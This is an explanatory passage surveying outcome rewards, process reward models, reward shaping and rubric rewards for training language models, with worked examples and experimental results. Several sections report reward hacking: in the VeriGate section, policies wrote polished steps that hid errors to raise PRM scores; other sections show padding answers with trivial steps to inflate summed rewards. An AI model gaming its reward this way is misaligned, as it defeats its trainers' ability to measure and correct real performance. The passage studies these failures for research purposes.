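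Their exponential gap comes from a problem with only two steps. The learner has to find a secret direction in a space of d dimensions. It picks a direction at step 1, and x is its similarity to the secret one, with 1 for a perfect match. The average rewards, with one of the paper's constants filled in, are:

- Step 1: (1 + x + max(0, x − 2/3)) / 3
- Step 2: (1 − x) / 3
- Total: (2 + max(0, x − 2/3)) / 3

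The step 2 reward shows how close the guess was. A learner that sees it can locate the secret direction by combining the results of a modest number of guesses, which grows roughly with d². In the total, the x from step 1 cancels the −x from step 2. The candidate directions are far enough apart that x is at most 2/3 for every wrong one, so all wrong guesses have the same average total, 2/3, and only the right one averages 7/9. A learner that sees only totals therefore has to try the candidates one by one, and with 100 dimensions there can be more than 600 million of them.

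This is consistent with the positive result, because any of those directions might be the right one and the coverage coefficient is as large as the number of directions. Step rewards avoid the search because x changes smoothly, so the reward for one direction gives information about the others. The cancellation is artificial, and nothing suggests that maths problems have rewards like these. Still, the example proves that any general theorem equating outcome feedback with step feedback needs an assumption such as good coverage.

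### Signals that fade over long chains

Outcomes can also lose information about early steps without any such cancellation. Suppose that at each step, a chain of reasoning that is on track has a 95% chance of staying on track, and one that has gone wrong has a 10% chance of recovering. After one step, a chain that started on track is 85 percentage points more likely to be on track than one that started off track. The gap falls to 72 points after two steps and 0.03 points after fifty.

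*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) proves a general version of this decay. If each step preserves at most a fraction η of the signal, the information that the outcome carries about step t shrinks as η^(H−t), where H − t is the number of steps remaining. The signal decays because different partial solutions lead to overlapping sets of continuations. The learner sees every step but has only the outcome to judge them by.

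The decay sets a *critical horizon*, the greatest distance from the outcome at which a given amount of data can still distinguish a good step from a bad one. Emadi's worked figures match the simplified formula

critical horizon ≈ ln(n × Δ²) / ln(1/η)

where n is the number of outcomes and Δ² is the strength of the signal before it fades. In Emadi's example, a factory tests 10,000 semiconductor wafers at the end of a 50-stage process, with Δ² = 0.2. If η is 0.85, the critical horizon is 47 stages, so the earliest stages need an inspection partway through. If η is 0.90, it is 72 stages, and final tests are enough. More data help only slowly. At η = 0.85, ten times as many wafers would extend the horizon by just 14 stages.

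Sampling many answers to the same prompt, as GRPO does, has a similar limit. If the answers' outcomes have a correlation of ρ, any number of answers is worth at most 1/ρ independent ones, or ten when ρ is 0.1. Emadi also offers an explanation for why PPO's second model made nearly constant predictions for early steps in earlier experiments. Under Emadi's assumptions, the data don't allow better predictions.

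Emadi places this setting outside the theorem by Jia and colleagues because the coverage ratio grows exponentially with the number of steps. The two results also answer different questions. Jia and colleagues ask whether a learner can find a policy with a high total reward, while Emadi asks whether it can tell if one step was good. When later steps erase most of the effect of an early mistake, failing to notice the mistake lowers the total reward only slightly. In the fifty-step example, fixing the first step would raise the chance of ending on track by only 0.03 percentage points. Missing such mistakes matters more if many small effects add up, or if the developers want valid reasoning for its own sake.

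For steps beyond the horizon, Emadi recommends intermediate checks, evenly spaced if every step loses signal at the same rate. But training on the sum of the step scores can favour a policy that succeeds less often. A policy that gets each of 100 steps right 99% of the time averages 99 right steps, but gets all 100 right in only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of attempts. A policy that gets every step right in 60% of attempts and half the steps wrong in the rest averages only 80 right steps, so the first policy would score higher. Emadi suggests starting with the sum, which is easier to learn from, and moving towards a reward for getting every step right as the policy improves.

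### Going beyond the base model

Language models don't start from random guesses. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, work out how much the starting point matters, using a simplified language model in which only the final layer learns. Each prompt has one correct answer of N tokens, with k possible tokens at each position. If the base model gives the correct answer with probability α, a form of policy gradient can raise that probability to 1 − ε with about

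(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

reward queries, leaving out logarithmic factors. Here γ is the margin by which the right next token stands out from the alternatives. No algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case.

1/α is roughly the number of attempts the base model needs for one success. With ten tokens and five options for each, a base model that picks the right token 80% of the time has an α of 11%, so 1/α is about 9. If it picks at random, 1/α is 9,765,625. 1/α equals the coverage ratio for all-or-nothing scoring, because a perfect policy produces the right answer 1/α times as often as the base model does. For a 100-token answer, even a model that picks the right token 80% of the time needs about 5 billion attempts for one success.

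Outcome rewards can therefore turn the base model's occasional successes into reliable ones. But on prompts where it almost never succeeds, the number of queries needed can grow exponentially with the length of the answer. The average error over all prompts depends on what Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu call the *likelihood quantile*, roughly the base model's chance of solving the hardest prompts it must master to reach the target. Different pre-training doesn't remove the barrier unless it already brings the error close to zero.

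Step rewards can avoid this exponential growth in queries. If the learner can check after every token whether the answer so far is correct, it only has to find one right token at a time. The number of queries then grows in proportion to N and, in the worst case, to k. With ten tokens and five options, k × N is 50, the same as the S × L that Xu and colleagues obtain for reports of the first error. In an experiment by Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, answers that started with near-zero probability stayed there under outcome rewards but became more likely under step rewards.

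The barrier is a worst-case result. Real problems often have many acceptable solutions, which raises α, and practice on easy problems may improve a model's chances on hard ones. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu cite experimental evidence both for and against the claim that outcome training takes language models beyond what their base models can do. The run in *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't settle the question, because the model already solved some of its AIME problems before training and so had successes to reinforce. The theorem supports the narrower prediction that step rewards should help most on long problems the base model almost never solves. The theorem also assumes a checker that judges every partial answer correctly, and real step scorers make mistakes.

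### When the feedback is wrong on average

Xu and colleagues need a weaker assumption, that feedback is *unbiased*, meaning that the true description of the task must fit the feedback at least as well, on average, as any other description. A critic may make occasional errors as long as those errors don't consistently favour a wrong description.

Under this assumption, they bound the learner's *regret*, the total reward it loses compared with always choosing the best action. Over T attempts, regret grows no faster than about T^(3/4) times the square root of the transfer eluder dimension. The average loss per attempt therefore shrinks towards zero, but halving the bound on this average takes 16 times as many attempts.

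If the learner's reading of the feedback can be off by Δ on average, the bound gains a term proportional to √Δ × T. The bound on average loss then levels off at around √Δ as attempts increase, instead of shrinking to zero. Small errors can weaken the bound a lot, because a Δ of 0.01 gives a √Δ of 0.1, on a scale where the best possible reward is 1.

In the ten-step problem, suppose the critic always mistakes the right option at step 4 for an error. When an attempt gets the first four steps right, the critic reports that the first error is at step 4. The learner then rules out the right option and is left with 62,500 candidate solutions, all wrong. A learner with only accurate verdicts would search for far longer, but it would not rule out the right solution.

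## Rewards for individual steps

Step rewards can replace one large search with many small ones, but only if something can judge an unfinished answer. Most intermediate steps have no reference answer, so trainers usually rely on a process reward model (PRM) to score them. How well this works depends on what the PRM's scores mean and how the trainer adds them up.

### Labels from people

In an early comparison at DeepMind, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained models on the school math problems of GSM8K, using either feedback on final answers or human judgments of each step. Both kinds of feedback led to similar rates of wrong final answers, and outcome feedback needed fewer labels. But step labels, or a reward model that approximated them, were necessary to make it rare for models to reach the right answer through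 faulty reasoning. The best system reduced final-answer errors from a previous best of 16.8% to 12.7%. Among solutions with the right answer, the share with reasoning errors fell from 14.0% to 3.4%.

Uesato and colleagues concluded that outcome feedback suits tasks whose results can be checked reliably and completely. They recommended step feedback for most other tasks, including those such as teaching, where people care about the reasoning itself.

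A year later, OpenAI ran a much larger study on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label each step of a model's solutions as positive, negative or neutral. Neutral meant misleading or unwise but technically valid. The dataset has 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To get the most out of each label, the researchers mostly showed people convincing wrong solutions, which the current PRM rated highly despite their wrong final answers, because the PRM had misjudged at least one step in each.

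The PRM learned to predict the probability that each step is correct. Its score for a whole solution was the product of these probabilities, which estimates the chance that every step is correct. Eight steps at 0.98 give 0.85, and a single step at 0.1 pulls the product below 0.1.

To test the PRM, the researchers sampled up to 1,860 solutions per problem and used it to select one. The selected solutions were correct on 78.2% of 500 test problems, a higher share than with either a reward model trained on outcomes or a majority vote among the answers. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, with 100 solutions per question, the PRM scored 72.9%, the outcome model 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

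Because the two reward models had been trained on different solutions, Lightman and colleagues also ran a cleaner comparison on small models. They used the large PRM in place of human labelers to give the same solutions either step labels or outcome labels. Step labels produced better results at every amount of data. The step labels stopped at the first mistake, so they contained no more information than an outcome label when a solution was correct, and their advantage came from showing where wrong solutions first went wrong. In the same set-up, choosing convincing wrong solutions to label made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

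The study's results show that step labels make a better reward model for choosing between answers. The study did not use the reward model's scores to train the model that wrote the solutions, as reinforcement learning would.

### Is the step correct, or does it help?

OpenAI's labelers judged whether each step was correct. Many later PRMs instead score the chance of reaching the right answer from that step, which Liu and colleagues call the step's value in their survey. A step can be correct without raising that chance. In the notebook problem, the line "52 is an even number" is true but doesn't help solve the problem.

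A step's value is easier to label automatically. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang and colleagues, 2023) cuts a solution off after each step, has a model finish it several times, and records how often the continuations reach the known answer. This requires no human labels but a lot of sampling. Labeling a ten-step solution with eight continuations per step means generating 80 continuations.

The labels are also noisy. If a step's true success rate is 50%, an estimate from eight continuations is typically off by about 18 percentage points. One simple rule marks a step as good if any continuation succeeds. If a policy recovers from a mistake one time in ten, this rule with eight continuations will mark the mistake as good 57% of the time (1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.57).

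A method called OmegaPRM uses a binary search to find the first error with fewer tests. It tests the middle of the solution, then the middle of the half that must contain the error, so a ten-step solution needs about four tests instead of ten. The search assumes that continuations rarely reach the correct answer after an error.

A value label also depends on which model writes the continuations. A strong model might correct the 44, while a weak one continues from it to 28. The same step would then get a high score with the strong model and a low score with the weak one.

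In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur and colleagues (2024) argue that a step's reward should be the change it makes in the chance of success. The flawed notebook solution described earlier had chances of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0 after its four steps. If the chance was 0.5 at the start, the progress rewards are +0.4, −0.8, 0 and −0.1. The faulty subtraction in step 2 accounts for nearly all of the penalty. Step 3 does correct arithmetic on a wrong number, so it gets a reward of 0, whereas a PRM that scores correctness would give it the maximum score.

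They measure the chance of success with a separate model, the *prover*. If the prover recovers from every mistake or fails no matter which steps came before, its chance of success never changes and all steps look alike. A useful prover is strong enough that a right step raises its chance of success, but weak enough that a wrong step lowers it. It therefore need not be stronger than the policy it helps to train.

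### Scores from probabilities and from written reasoning

An *implicit* PRM needs neither step labels nor extra continuations. The trainer takes a language model, keeps a frozen reference copy, and trains the other copy on whole answers marked right or wrong. The score of a step is

score(step) = β × log( π(step | text so far) / π_ref(step | text so far) )

where π is the trained copy, π_ref is the reference and β is a scaling constant. Training raises the total of these scores for right answers and lowers it for wrong ones. The total is a sum with one term per token, so every token gets a score for free. If the trained copy gives the wrong "44" a probability of 2% and the reference gives it 8%, the score is β × log(0.25), or −1.39β.

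Like the method that Jia and colleagues analyse, this method fits step rewards so that their sum matches the total reward for the answer. A model can therefore correctly predict that an answer is wrong while attributing the error to the wrong token.

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) describes another way to get token scores from outcome labels. An ordinary reward model learns to compare finished responses, and its scores before the last token are mostly noise. Nikulkov adds two penalties during training. One penalizes the difference between each intermediate score and the final score, and the other penalizes the difference between each intermediate score and the score at the next token. Both are smallest when each intermediate score equals the expected final score given the text so far. The change in score when a token is added then estimates that token's contribution.

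In one example, a response lists the first ten Fibonacci numbers but gives 10 instead of 8. The score drops sharply at the error, then partly recovers over the correct numbers that follow. For the largest model tested, with 32 billion weights, scores taken halfway through two responses identified the better one 88.9% of the time, compared with 60.1% for an ordinary reward model. Accuracy on finished responses hardly changed.

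Scores learned from outcomes are still much less accurate than the best PRMs trained on step labels. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a maths solution, Nikulkov's method scored 44.9 and the best implicit PRM 43.2, compared with 78.3 for a PRM trained on step labels. That PRM has 72 billion weights and the other two have 8 billion each, so its size probably explains part of the gap.

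Other PRMs, several of which Liu and colleagues describe, write an analysis before giving a score. ThinkPRM learned from long written checks of solutions, and GenPRM also writes and runs code. StepWiser learned by reinforcement learning, with the change in the success rate of sampled continuations as its target, so a PRM that reasons in words can score progress as well as correctness. In the comparisons the survey collects, reward models that write their reasoning usually beat ones that output only a number. However, they are slower and more expensive to run, and they have the same biases as other language-model judges.

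### Choosing answers and training on the scores

A PRM that is good at picking answers can still be a poor reward for reinforcement learning. Picking one answer out of N doesn't change the policy, so it can make a given answer at most N times as likely. If the policy writes a particular misleading answer once in a million attempts, picking from 1,860 attempts returns it less than 0.2% of the time, however highly the PRM scores it. Reinforcement learning has no such limit because every update makes high-scoring answers more likely, so a rare answer that the PRM wrongly scores highly can become the usual one.

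*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) trained models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters using the product of a PRM's step scores as the reward, without checking the final answer. The smaller model averaged 10.0% over six maths benchmarks, compared with 24.8% after ordinary outcome training. The larger model scored only about a point lower than it did with outcome training. On a set of hard problems, the PRM's score rose quickly while the share of right answers stayed almost flat. The policy had learned to write tidy, numbered steps that included a basic error.

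Scoring the policy's answers with a second PRM revealed the problem. After this training, answers to the hard problems averaged 0.51 under the PRM used as the reward but 0.03 under Math-Shepherd's PRM, which was not used in training.

DeepSeek tried step rewards before its main run and dropped them. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons. In general reasoning, it is hard to say where one step ends and the next begins. It is also hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct, because automatic labels may not be good enough and human labels don't scale. Finally, a trained process reward model (PRM) leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes computing time and complicates the whole system. DeepSeek still found PRMs useful for ranking finished answers.

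Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) also had no success with step rewards in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*. They trained three small models, of 0.6 to 3 billion weights, on long chains of equations or logical rules, where half of the questions had no answer and the model had to recognise this. They tried dividing solutions into steps at sentences, line breaks and explicit tags, and took scores from a language-model judge, a program that compared intermediate values with the true ones, and measures of the model's uncertainty. They also tried rewarding the reasoning and the final answer separately, and blending the two rewards. None of these methods gave a useful signal for any of the models on either task.

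The appendix describing these attempts reports no accuracy figures, so it is unclear how close any of them came to working. The program that matched values is the most informative case because it scored steps against known truth, which makes a bad judge a less likely explanation for the failure. Putting one correct solution into every group of sampled answers did work. On the equation task, one model trained with GRPO had learned to reply "Unknown" to everything, which scored 50%. With the added solutions it reached 99.3%, although the other two models improved much less.

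Other experiments support step rewards. Setlur and colleagues report that rewarding progress made reinforcement learning five to six times as sample-efficient as using an outcome reward model, and raised accuracy by more than six percentage points. PRIME, a method from Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), keeps retraining an implicit PRM on the policy's latest answers, using only right-or-wrong checks as labels. Training on outcomes alone needed about 2.5 times as many samples. The retraining addresses DeepSeek's third objection because it keeps the PRM up to date with the policy, and it adds little expense because the labels are free.

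Liu and colleagues survey such results and find that PRMs are often better than outcome reward models for choosing among answers or guiding a search. They find the advantage less clear in reinforcement learning, where outcome rewards sometimes do better.

### Step scores only where outcomes give no signal

VeriGate, a method from Agrawal and colleagues, uses the PRM's step scores only when every answer in a group is wrong, because outcome rewards then give GRPO nothing to learn from. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, VeriGate applies ordinary GRPO. Groups with no right answer are common. Before training, the smaller model failed every attempt on 45.6% of the MATH problems and on 82.9% of a harder set. One pass of GRPO over the problems reduced these shares only to 39.9% and 78.2%.

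VeriGate gives each step in the failed groups the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps, then subtracts the group's average and divides by the standard deviation. The table shows the average over the six benchmarks, calculated from the paper's separate results.

| Training signal | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes only (GRPO) | 24.8% | 42.0% |
| Outcomes only (Dr. GRPO) | 26.6% | not reported |
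| Product of step scores only | 10.0% | 40.9% |
| VeriGate's step scores only | 21.7% | not reported |
| Outcomes, with the product for failed groups | 26.7% | not reported |
| Outcomes, with step scores for failed groups (VeriGate) | 27.8% | 43.6% |

Restoring the outcome check made by far the largest difference, raising the product of step scores from 10.0% to 26.7%. Keeping the scores separate for each step added about one more point. Dr. GRPO, which uses no PRM, came within 1.2 points of VeriGate.

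The paper's headline gains of about 20% and 12% match the averages of the relative improvement on each benchmark. In percentage points, the gains are 3.0 and 1.6. About two thirds of the smaller model's gain comes from one benchmark, AMC, where accuracy rose from 15.1% to 27.7%.

VeriGate also relies on the PRM for harder problems, where Agrawal and colleagues found that its scores were a poor match for correctness. The PRM's scores matched correctness fairly well on MATH problems, but many right solutions to harder problems received low scores. On the hardest problems, Math-Shepherd's PRM rated answers 0.14 after training with VeriGate and 0.03 after training on the product, but the share of right answers was about the same, at 1.6% and 1.7%.

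### How extra steps raise the reward

If a trainer adds up the step scores, the flawed notebook solution, with scores of 1, 0, 1 and 1, gets 3 points. The policy could earn six more by appending six true but useless remarks, such as "52 is an even number".

| Solution | Sum | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, four steps | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong, four steps | 3 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Wrong, with six true remarks added | 9 | 0.9 | 0 |

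Summing the step scores rates the padded wrong solution more than twice as high as the right one. Taking the mean doesn't solve the problem, since padding still raises the wrong solution's mean from 0.75 to 0.9. The version in *DeepSeekMath* subtracts the group's average from each score before summing, so an extra step raises the total only if it scores above average, as true but trivial remarks usually do.

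Gernitis's 2026 Stanford student project, *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density*, recorded what happens when a policy learns this. The project was designed to test the prediction from *LoRA Without Regret* that denser rewards need larger adapters.

Gernitis trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a model with 1.7 billion weights, on MATH problems with three kinds of reward:

- The outcome reward was a check of the final answer.
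- The process reward was a score from Math-Shepherd's PRM at the end of every line. The PRM did not have the right answer.
- The distillation reward scored every token by how much more probable it was under a larger model, Qwen3-8B, than under the policy.

For each reward, Gernitis trained adapters of rank 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 and also trained all the weights. Each setup was run with three random seeds, for 54 runs in total. A run had 100 updates, each on 16 answers of at most 1,536 tokens.

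| Reward | Accuracy, averaged over runs | Rank-1 adapter | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 37.5% | | |
| Outcome | 52% | 55.0% | 55.3% |
| Process, at its peak | 48% | 46.7% | 48.3% |
| Process, at the end | 0% | | |
| Distillation | 43% | 42.7% | 42.0% |

A rank-1 adapter was enough for every reward. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because the process runs could hardly have filled the smallest adapter. Each run used 1,600 answers. If every answer had 100 steps and each score carried one bit, that would be 160,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for this model holds at least 340,000 by the figures Gernitis cites. The distillation runs, with hundreds of scores per answer, tested the adapter's capacity more.

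The accuracy of the process runs peaked between updates 20 and 40, then fell to zero at every rank and with all weights trained. The policy's responses had grown so long that they hit the 1,536-token limit before reaching a final answer.

Gernitis traces the collapse to summing the scores. Summing many scores produces large advantages, whose spread peaked at about 9, compared with 1 or less for the other two rewards. This acts like a learning rate nine times too high. The peak came at update 28 on average, while answers were still short. Answers reached the length limit around update 70, and accuracy collapsed around update 79. This order fits the explanation, but Gernitis didn't run a version without summing, so the experiment doesn't prove it.

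Distillation gave the most frequent scores and trained stably. Its answers also grew to the length limit, but they still contained final answers, as the larger model's did. The trainer used each token's score without adding the scores of later tokens. So the frequency of rewards can't have caused the runs with process rewards to fail.

This small study covers one task and one model size, and its accuracy figures come from 100 test problems, so they are uncertain by about five percentage points. It also used a crude rule to count steps, treating every line break as the start of a new one. A length limit on rewarded steps or a better way of dividing answers into steps might have prevented the collapse.

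In *Stop Summation*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) instead value a solution by its lowest step score, because a chain of reasoning is only as good as its worst step. In the padded example, the minimum stays at 0 however many remarks the policy adds. To fit the minimum into algorithms that expect a sum, they reweight the scores to give the lowest nearly all the weight. In their experiments, training on plain sums collapsed almost at once, while training on the minimum reached about the same accuracy as outcome rewards with 30% as many updates.

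Scoring a solution by its lowest-scoring step can still go wrong, because a solution with very few steps has few chances of a low score. A policy may therefore gain by writing less or by packing everything into one step. Cheng and colleagues got their best model by also checking the final answer on a tenth of the problems.

Even with a perfect PRM and no padding, a sum can favour the wrong policy, as the earlier 100-step calculation showed.

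### Step rewards that keep the best policy

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out which extra rewards are safe to add in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Their theorem concerns *shaping*, the practice of adding bonuses to a reward to speed up learning. The trainer picks any function Φ that assigns a number, the *potential*, to every state, and pays a bonus for moving from state s to state s′ of

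F(s, s′) = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which multiplies a reward's value for each move of delay. Bonuses of this form never change which policies are best, but every other form of bonus changes them in at least one environment.

For example, suppose an agent starts in a hall, can step to a door and back, and gets a reward of 1 for going outside, which ends the episode. Rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step. To encourage the agent to go outside, a trainer adds a reward of 0.5 each time it reaches the door. Going straight out then has a discounted return of 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4. Walking back and forth between the hall and the door forever has a return of 0.5 / (1 − 0.81) = 2.63, so the best policy never goes outside.

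Now let the potential be 0 in the hall, 0.5 at the door and 0 outside. Reaching the door gives a bonus of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Going back to the hall gives −0.5, which is discounted to −0.45 because it comes one move later, so the round trip adds nothing. Going straight out gives a total of 0.45 + 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.9, the same as without bonuses. On any path, each later potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the starting potential is left. That is the same for every policy, so the bonuses don't change how policies rank.

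In a written solution, a natural potential is the chance of success given the text so far. With no discount, the bonus for a step is the change in that chance, which is the progress reward from Setlur and colleagues. If the last value is the checker's verdict, the intermediate values cancel, and the progress rewards for an answer add up to the verdict minus the starting chance. Filler that doesn't change the chance of success earns 0. A PRM's raw scores and per-step marks for correctness don't cancel in this way.

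The cancellation is easy to break. If the last value comes from a learned reward model instead of a checker, as in Nikulkov's token scores, the rewards add up to that model's score for the finished answer. Padding alone then doesn't raise the total, but exploiting the model's errors does. Subtracting a group average from every step's reward, as GRPO with step scores does, shifts each reward by a fixed amount, so the total depends on the answer's length again.

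The guarantee also limits how much such rewards can help. If the trainer credits each step with all the rewards from that point on, the bonuses after state s add up to −Φ(s), which acts as a baseline and leaves the expected update unchanged. On a prompt the policy never solves, the expected update is therefore still zero. To learn from such a prompt, the trainer has to credit a step mainly with its own change in potential, but an inaccurate potential can then reinforce the wrong steps.

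Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, prove a similar guarantee for another step reward, designed for robots. They train a classifier to tell the moves in past successful episodes from those in failed ones. On top of the outcome reward, the policy receives a capped bonus for moves typical of success and a capped penalty for moves typical of failure. Every policy that is best under this combined reward is also best under the outcome reward alone, provided that an action always has the same result in a given situation and that simple counts of past moves replace the classifier. This holds because a move that led to success once can do so again.

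In simulated kitchen tasks, a robot model with 3.3 billion weights reached 90% success in about half as many steps as it needed with outcome rewards. On a real robot arm, success rose above 80% on all three tasks, while outcome rewards alone produced no improvement on two of them. The assumption fits plain reasoning better than robots, because adding a token to a text always has the same result. But Tsao and colleagues leave language models to future work.

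Rewards that preserve the best policy also preserve any fault in the outcome check. If the checker accepts a right answer reached by invalid reasoning, a policy that reasons this way loses nothing under potential-based shaping. Uesato and colleagues reduced faulty reasoning from 14.0% to 3.4%, but this depended on feedback that distinguishes between two solutions with the same answer. A trainer who wants such a reduction has to change which policy is best, and then depends on the step labels being right.

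## Rubrics and checklists as rewards

Step rewards suit problems that divide into steps and have a known answer. Advice on treating a burn has no such steps or answer, but a trainer can still grade it with a rubric, which splits "Is this a good reply?" into smaller questions for a judge. Rubrics can also supplement a check of the final answer. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise faulty reasoning in maths solutions whose final answers are right.

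### From criteria to a number

Suppose a user asks how to treat a minor burn. Here is an invented rubric with five criteria, one of them negative, and a judge's marks for two replies.

| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to cool the burn under running water | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Says when to see a doctor | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Says to cover the burn with a clean dressing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
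| Says not to break blisters | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Recommends putting ice on the burn | −4 | 0 | 1 |

A common formula for the reward is

reward = sum of (weight × mark) over all criteria / sum of the positive weights

The positive weights add up to 10, so Reply A gets (5 + 1 + 1) / 10 = 0.7 and Reply B gets (5 + 3 + 1 − 4) / 10 = 0.5. A reply that recommended ice and nothing else would get −0.4. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) and *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) both use this formula, though the judge in *DR Tulu* can also give half marks.

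*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces negative weights with positive weights for avoiding mistakes. The last criterion would become "Doesn't recommend ice", with a weight of +4, and the replies would get 11/14 = 0.79 and 9/14 = 0.64. This adds 4 points to every reply's score and changes the divisor from 10 to 14, but GRPO computes the same advantages either way because it standardises rewards within the group. The divisor matters in Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

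The judge usually marks each criterion yes or no. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead have the judge score each criterion from 0 to 100, and they average 25 sampled scores. Because language models are bad at counting, the researchers also run a short program for criteria such as "contains the letter R at least three times" and average its result with the judge's score. Scoring two responses to each of 130,000 instructions took about four days on eight high-end processors.

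These marks contain errors. Rezaei and colleagues compared several judges with human markers using AUC, which is roughly the chance that a judge scores a met criterion above an unmet one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and the judges averaged 0.81 on general questions and 0.77 on expert ones.

A weighted sum also discards information about which criteria a response met, and newer methods try to keep some of it. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, borrow a model from exam design. The model estimates how hard each criterion is and how well it separates good responses from bad ones, then infers a response's quality from the whole pattern of marks. *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026) groups criteria by the capability they test and uses the groups throughout training. Models trained this way scored up to 7.6 points higher on science questions than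 those trained with reinforcement learning without the groups.

### From fixed principles to a rubric for each prompt

Early versions of this approach used the same criteria for many prompts. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write one list of principles, and a language model uses it to revise its own answers and choose the better of two. A reward model trained on those choices gives each answer a single score.

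OpenAI's rule-based rewards, published in 2024, came closer to a rubric. A judge checks the response to a risky request against short statements, such as that it apologises or that it lectures the user. The trainer adds the weighted results to the score from an ordinary reward model. Some types of request call for a refusal and others for help.

A general rubric can't list the facts that a good answer to a particular question needs. Gunjal and colleagues found that four generic criteria, such as being concise and correct, worked worse than rubrics written for each prompt. When Shao and colleagues trained a model with one general rubric, the model's scores fell on three of four research benchmarks.

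Experts can write specific criteria, but hiring them is expensive, so language models write most training rubrics. Physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for HealthBench, a test built on 5,000 medical conversations. Gunjal and colleagues instead gave a model each question with a reference answer and asked for 7 to 20 criteria, labelled Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. Viswanathan and colleagues had four models of different sizes answer each instruction, then asked a larger model to list the ways a response could fail. A model trained with the resulting checklists scored 75.3% on FollowBench, a test of following detailed instructions, compared with 72.8% for a model trained with checklists written from the instruction alone.

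### Gains over a single score

The simplest alternative to a rubric is a judge that rates each response from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues compared the two by training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and testing it on 1,000 others.

| What the judge used | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric a model wrote without the reference answer | 32.0% |
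| Rubric a model wrote with the reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric people wrote | 34.8% |

Using either a rubric or a reference answer alone added about 8 points, while using a rubric based on the reference answer added 12. So part of the benefit attributed to rubrics comes from the expert knowledge in the reference answer. HealthBench grades with rubrics, which may favour models trained on them. In a separate experiment on multiple-choice science questions, rubrics gave a relative improvement of at most 7% over plain ratings.

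For every rubric result in the table, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one rating from 1 to 10 instead of using the weighted formula. This did better overall than adding up the marks. Since the policy also received a single rating when there was no rubric, the gain probably came from more accurate ratings rather than more detailed feedback. Another result supports this explanation: judges with a rubric were better at telling a clinician-approved answer from a deliberately worsened copy, and small judges improved most.

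The exact weights mattered little. Removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls left it at 37.2%. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%.

Viswanathan and colleagues used checklists to choose the better response in each pair. They kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on any single criterion, which required a score for each criterion, not just a total. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better response in each pair more likely relative to the worse one.

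| Source of the preferences | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Judge without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The first three benchmarks test whether a model follows detailed instructions, and the last two compare its replies to ordinary requests with another model's. The comparison with the plain judge is the most informative because both methods used the same judge model and 25 scores per response. Training on the judge's scores without a checklist made the policy worse on all five benchmarks. The checking programs explain only part of the difference, since the policy still reached 73.8 on FollowBench without them.

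Skywork, a reward model trained on preference data, did better than the checklists on ordinary requests, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval. It was also more accurate at predicting which of two responses people prefer. As with step rewards, the method that judged finished answers more accurately did not always provide better rewards for training.

Model-written rubrics don't always beat a plain rating. In experiments by Rezaei and colleagues, training on ratings and training on rubrics written by OpenAI's o3-mini both raised the score on general questions from 55.4 to 58.8. Human-written rubrics raised it to 61.0. In *Autorubric* (2026), a small run with expert-written criteria raised the average rubric score from 0.756 to 0.795. That probably overstates the gain, because the researchers used the same prompts to pick the best version of the model and to measure its score. The responses became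 a third shorter, so the model wasn't earning points by writing more.

### Errors among the best-scoring responses

As a policy improves, more of its responses meet every criterion and tie at the top. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that mistakes in ranking these responses do the most damage. Their argument starts from the policy that best trades off reward against a penalty for drifting from the base model:

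new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

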